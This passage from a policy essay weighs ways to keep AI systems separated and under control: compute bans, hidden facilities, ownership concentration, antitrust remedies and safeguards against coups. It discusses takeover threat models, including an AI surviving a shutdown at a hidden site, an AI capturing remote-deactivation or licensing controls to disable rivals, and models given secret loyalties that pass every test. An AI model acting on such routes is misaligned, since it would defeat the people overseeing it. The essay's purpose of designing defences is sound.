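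A research ban would also have to cover research by AI systems, and the reply is weaker in that case. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing model is not doing dangerous research. When they wrote in 2025, it was not obvious to them that existing models could contribute much to such research. The coding and research gains that Anthropic and others have since reported make that assumption less safe. An AI system on its own isolated hardware could look for more efficient methods without any human researchers for inspectors to interview, so checking what the chips are running matters more than limiting their number.

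### Hidden facilities

Scher and colleagues roughly estimate how hard it is to find sites of different sizes. These estimates are easier to judge when compared with how quickly each site could reach the ban's threshold. The power figures assume about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its supporting equipment, and the times assume the same speed per chip as before.

| Size in H100s | Rough power use | Can governments find it? | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
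|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | Easily | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | Probably, with little difficulty | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | 140 kW | Difficult below this size | 117 days |
| 16 | 22 kW | Very difficult | 2 years |

Sites with 100 to 1,000 chips are troublesome because they could break the ban within weeks or months while using no more power than an office block or a small factory. Governments would have other ways to find them, including sales records, interviews with technicians who build data centres, and inspections at short notice. People who work at a hidden site can also report it. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would give whistleblowers who expose illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed House approval.

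A hidden computing site is a greater threat to a ban on AI training than to equal computing power among AI systems. A system with 100,000 declared chips would gain only 1% more computing power by adding 1,000 secret ones. The greater danger is that a copy of the system at the hidden site would survive a shutdown of every known site.

### One state breaks the agreement

A government could also break the rules openly by expelling the inspectors, connecting its isolated data centres and training one system on all of them. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach 100 times the MIRI draft's limit on training computation in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which they call breakout. They estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough to break out. They chose to keep the chips because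 people benefit from using existing models.

Their draft would make breakout slower and riskier. Inspectors could restrict the links between chips in advance, and the two leading countries could limit how many new chips anyone makes. Countries outside the agreement could not buy chips, and offenders would face sanctions. These measures might work against a small country, but the United States and China would be much harder to punish. Scher and colleagues also say partial agreements would not last. If the United States paused alone, it might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pact between the two without global enforcement might last a couple of years.

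Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage instead. This does not need a signed agreement, but every state must be able to see what its rivals are doing and judge it correctly, because a routine expansion might look like a bid for dominance. To reduce that risk, they recommend that states give one another some view into their data centres, agree in advance how a conflict would escalate and build the sites far from cities.

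If AI systems are isolated and a rival state destroys the data centre of one that is well ahead, the second strongest system becomes the leader, with no other system close behind it. States would have to be ready to act against the new leader too, even if it belonged to the state that carried out the first attack.

### Few sites or many

Nearly all of these controls work better when the chips are in a few known places. Scher and colleagues would forbid countries from spreading their chips over too many sites to monitor, and would let the agreement's technical staff order them to concentrate the chips further. They suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an airport with international flights. Concentrated chips are also easier to attack if a state breaks the agreement, which they count as an advantage because it deters breakout. Separation instead calls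 for many sites that have nothing in common.

The estimates of what governments can find suggest a compromise of medium-sized sites. If the world had one million H100s split among ten sites of 100,000, governments could easily find every site, but an AI system that captured one would gain 10% of the world's chips. With 1,000 sites of 1,000, it would gain only 0.1%, but governments might not find them all. With 100 sites of 10,000, governments could probably find every site, and an AI system that captured one would gain 1%. Companies that train models on more than 10,000 chips would have to accept smaller models or connect several sites, which would undermine the separation.

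This compromise fails if a single break-in can give access to many sites, and the enforcement system could make that possible. The MIRI draft lists remote deactivation as a possible tool, which would let the governing council disable chips whose use nobody could verify. An AI system that took control of this mechanism could switch off all its rivals without access to their data centres. The register would also be valuable to an intruder, because it would list the location, number and connections of every large cluster. Every system in the register would depend on it, as OpenAI's agents all depended on the package library.

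The danger is smaller for tools that only provide information. Several bodies can each keep their own copy of a register or run their own location checks, and the MIRI draft has the United States and China verify compliance separately. Tools that can stop a chip from running are harder to share safely. Suppose two authorities must both renew the kind of licence Foster describes, and an AI system has an independent 5% chance of gaining control of each. It has only a 0.25% chance of controlling both, which would let it license its own chips against everyone's wishes. But it has an almost 10% chance of controlling at least one, which is enough to block a rival's licence. If a renewal from either authority were enough, the two chances would be reversed.

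Three authorities would be safer than two if any two of them could renew a licence. An AI system would then need to control two of them either to license itself or to block a rival, and the chance of that is about 0.7%. This assumes that controlling one authority does not make it easier to control another, which would be false if they all bought their licensing software from the same supplier. The MIRI draft's council would start with two members, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues are willing to add more, but prefer to keep the number small so that the council can act quickly.

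People could also capture the controls. In the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would create some routes to authoritarian rule, although they think the present course carries a greater risk of it. The two governments on the council could agree to use the controls against everyone else, and vetoes would not prevent that.

The draft allows private ownership of chips and of large data centres, which would be supervised. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this a light burden because cloud customers already work this way. But the move would put many owners' AI systems in one building, on one operator's network and power supply, and that operator could merge them.

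## Who owns the separated systems

A barrier between two AI systems does little to prevent one from dominating if one company owns the machines on both sides. That company could remove the barrier, or choose which system gets the next delivery of chips, without any AI system breaking a rule. Keeping systems apart therefore takes separate owners and suppliers as well as separate machines.

### Users and owners of computing power

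The research organisation Epoch AI estimates how much compute the leading AI laboratories use in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that could do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic. The table combines the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with the suppliers named in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Laboratory | Compute used, December 2025 | Likely range | Who owns most of the hardware |
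|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon and Google, joined in 2026 by SpaceX and CoreWeave |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

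OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, and several suppliers serve more than one laboratory. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google rents chips to Anthropic and has agreed to rent them to Meta, although its own laboratory, DeepMind, competes with both. Google also rents chips from a competitor. According to Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire*, it pays SpaceX, which owns the laboratory that makes the Grok models, about $920 million a month for some 110,000 Nvidia processors.

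Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* roughly estimates that 16 million H100 equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI, the largest user, had about 11% of that. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone held roughly 25%. If every laboratory had been isolated with the compute it was using at the end of 2025, Google would still have owned more than twice as much as any laboratory used.

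In the filing for its stock market flotation, published in October 2026, Anthropic calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they could favour their own models. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon also owns about 9% of Anthropic.

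Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are larger than any of these and easier to end. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion under contracts that run into 2029. From early 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX, which owns a rival laboratory, could then lawfully take back a large block of Anthropic's machines within a few months. It has a strong commercial reason not to, since one customer, which Bloomberg's source identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter.

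Some hardware is already close to physically separate. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic that held about 470,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about 40% of Anthropic's total. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the only or main user, in which case other laboratories' systems would share little of the hardware. But the campus is owned by Amazon, which also develops AI models.

A laboratory can reduce its dependence on cloud companies by building its own data centres. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to do this. Doing so would not separate Anthropic's own models from one another. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes the company as saying it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

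### Separate owners with the same suppliers

Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make up the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. Anthropic uses four of the five, so a flaw in one design would not affect all its computers. There is less choice further down the supply chain, where nearly all advanced chips depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines.

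Isolating the systems would not remove this dependence. A hidden fault in a common chip would be present in every isolated data centre that used it. A supplier can also make two equally equipped AI systems unequal by always filling one owner's orders first. During earlier shortages, TSMC gave priority to Apple over makers of networking and PC chips, according to the legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

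### Structural separation

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They find the chip and cloud layers highly concentrated and expect them to stay that way. Data centres cost too much for most firms to build. Customers find it expensive to switch providers, and some businesses say even a 20% discount would not persuade them to move. Each cloud also attracts developers who then build for it.

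A firm that owns several layers can use its power in one to gain an advantage in another. A cloud provider might give its own AI laboratory scarce chips first, or charge a rival laboratory more. Structural separation prevents this by barring a firm from owning both layers. Applying it to the cloud would make Google choose between renting out data centres and developing AI models, and would treat computing capacity as a utility, like electricity.

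The alternative to structural separation is a nondiscrimination rule, which lets a firm keep both businesses if it treats rivals the same as its own divisions. Regulators then have to check prices and terms, often with the help of customers who may be afraid to complain about a supplier they need. Separation is easier to enforce, because a firm breaks the rule by being in the forbidden business at all. But an independent cloud company could still refuse customers or overcharge them, so Narechania and Sitaraman see the two kinds of rule as complementary.

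The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying goods in which they had an interest, so that a railway that owned coal mines could not squeeze out other mine owners. In 1909 the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly, allowing a railway to carry coal from a genuinely separate company in which it held shares. Railways could keep much of their hold on coal through shareholdings, and it took until 1920 for the Court to order the break-up of some of the main combinations. A rule for AI would have the same weakness if it covered only outright ownership. It would force Google to give up DeepMind but would not affect Amazon's 9% stake in Anthropic or the spending commitments between the two companies.

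Narechania and Sitaraman give a more successful example from telecommunications. Rules that separated carrying internet traffic from providing services over it, combined with nondiscrimination rules, helped those services grow exceptionally fast.

The antitrust remedy conflicts with the physical one, however. Structural separation gives clouds and models different owners but leaves many AI systems on the same machines. A cloud utility open to all customers on equal terms is a shared pool, so an AI system with enough money could buy a growing share of it, and an intruder that took over the operator's controls would reach every laboratory at once. Narechania and Sitaraman also propose rules that make it easier to move work between clouds, whereas physical isolation is meant to make that impossible.

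Isolation could also worsen concentration, because each isolated system needs its own spare chips and generators. That would raise the capital cost of entering the industry, and fewer firms could afford it. Public ownership is one answer. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a publicly run cloud, and a cooperative one that universities, nonprofits and government would jointly own. Either could run a separate system for an owner with no commercial stake in the other systems.

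One argument against separation is that it could reduce investment. The Supreme Court has warned that forcing a firm to share its infrastructure may discourage both the firm and its rivals from building any. Separating cloud companies from AI laboratories would also cut off a source of money for the laboratories. Amazon, for example, has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic.

### What competition authorities have done

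Since 2025, authorities have studied these ties more than they have cut them. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for a laboratory to change cloud providers and could give the provider sensitive information about the laboratory, but they ordered no changes.

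In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI without controlling it. The same month, in a case about Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its stake in Anthropic. That July the British authority recommended investigating Amazon and Microsoft under newer powers over digital markets, and in November the European Commission began examining whether their cloud services should come under its rules for dominant online platforms. None of these steps separated a cloud business from an AI laboratory. In its 2026 filing, Anthropic says that its ties to the cloud companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

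### A monopoly held by people

Even if every isolated system had its own owner and suppliers, each owner would have sole control of a powerful machine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists both the danger that a superintelligence will seize power and the danger that whoever controls it will. Barriers that keep an AI under its owners' control make the AI less likely to dominate, but they don't restrain the owners.

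*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a common argument, the "dominance doctrine", for why the owners might succeed. On this view, once AI systems do most AI research, a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and can easily neutralise its opponents. Amadori and colleagues point out that this assumes the owners can control such a system. Some experts expect them to lose control, and others doubt that AI will be powerful enough to overturn the military balance. Good containment makes the assumption about control more plausible, so preventing an AI from dominating could make it easier for its owners to dominate.

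The blog Planned Obsolescence describes how this might happen inside a company. If a lead of a few months grew in this way, the company might have a system that no other AI could defend against, and governments would have to rely on that company's AI for protection from it. The company might also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons.

Most of a laboratory's computing is already hidden from customers. Tom's Hardware calculated that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. This is normal for a company developing new products and is not evidence of its intentions. But competitors and officials learn a good deal about a model by using it, which they could not do if it never left an air-gapped building.

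A few people can also hold formal control. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. They hold a special class of share and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust meant to oversee the company. This is a commentator's reading of the filing. Founders of other technology companies have similar powers, but such control matters more if the company owns a system that nobody else can match.

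### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why AI could remove an old protection against coups. Anyone trying to seize a state has needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, and enough refusals could stop the attempt. AI systems that did those people's jobs might not refuse. The paper describes three ways this could help a small group seize power.

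Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Physical separation hardly affects this, because an AI that runs an army has to be connected to it.

The people who build an AI could also give it a secret loyalty, so that it passes every test and serves them later. Isolation makes it harder for outsiders to tamper with the model, but insiders who could plant a loyalty still have access, and fewer independent testers can look for one.

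A few senior people could have exclusive access to an AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design. Isolation creates this condition unless the owners give others access. The rules that protect a model's weights from spies also determine who may use the model for planning, and a security officer who enforces them may have no authority to question what a chief executive does with its answers.

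### Safeguards against owners

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to limit in advance what officials may use AI for, oversee the leading projects and buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. It would be harder for any one company to subvert an army that used several companies' models.

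MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties within and between countries. They want people to set up these arrangements before AI speeds up research, because agreements to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will be ahead, and human institutions may be too slow to negotiate them later. However, compute inspectors would prefer to have the data centres and chip facilities in a few places.

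The owner of an isolated system could share access to it without sharing its weights. A legislature, a court and an opposition party could each send the system questions through a channel that the owner could not read or block. Each would learn roughly what the system could do, and could use it to check the owner's claims. The owner would have to accept that the system gave them answers as good as those the owner receives, and outside auditors would need to test this.

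Another measure would divide control of the isolation among several organizations. Guillotine requires five of its seven administrators to agree before a model's isolation is loosened. If the company that owned the system employed all seven, this rule would protect the company from the model, but it would not stop the company from loosening the isolation. If the company employed only three, and the rest came from a regulator, a foreign government and an independent laboratory, it could not loosen the isolation alone. The administrators would also have to control who used the system, because the company might be able to misuse it without loosening the isolation.

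### A few secured projects or many

The main argument for having only a few projects is security. RAND doubted that companies could protect weights from the most capable states without help from national security agencies, and a government could help two projects more easily than ten. Each additional project also means more staff to vet and more copies of weights to guard. If each project had an independent 3% chance of losing control of its system or having it stolen, the chance of at least one failure would be about 6% with two projects and 26% with ten.

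Planned Obsolescence considers keeping several companies evenly matched as a protection against any one of them, but notes that a tighter race leaves developers less time to work on controlling AI. Keeping the companies evenly matched would also be difficult.

The argument for having many projects is that they can restrain one another's owners. For a rough estimate of how well they must do this, suppose there is a 2% chance that the leaders of any given project will try to seize power. If only one project exists and nobody else can stop it, the risk of a takeover is 2%. With ten projects, the chance that at least one group tries is about 18%, so the others must defeat about nine out of ten attempts to bring the risk below 2%. With n projects, they must defeat all but roughly one in n attempts.

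That standard is too strict if rivals also deter attempts, since leaders who expect to fail have less reason to try. It is too lenient if several projects might join forces, or if one is so far ahead that the others could do little to stop it. Isolation makes the standard harder to meet, because a project cannot defeat an attempt it cannot see.

A small number of highly secured projects would need outsiders to do the monitoring that rivals might otherwise do. Planned Obsolescence argues that a third party must be able to verify what AI companies do. If one government both protected the projects and supplied all the inspectors, its leaders would have the exclusive access that the arrangement was meant to deny a company's owners.
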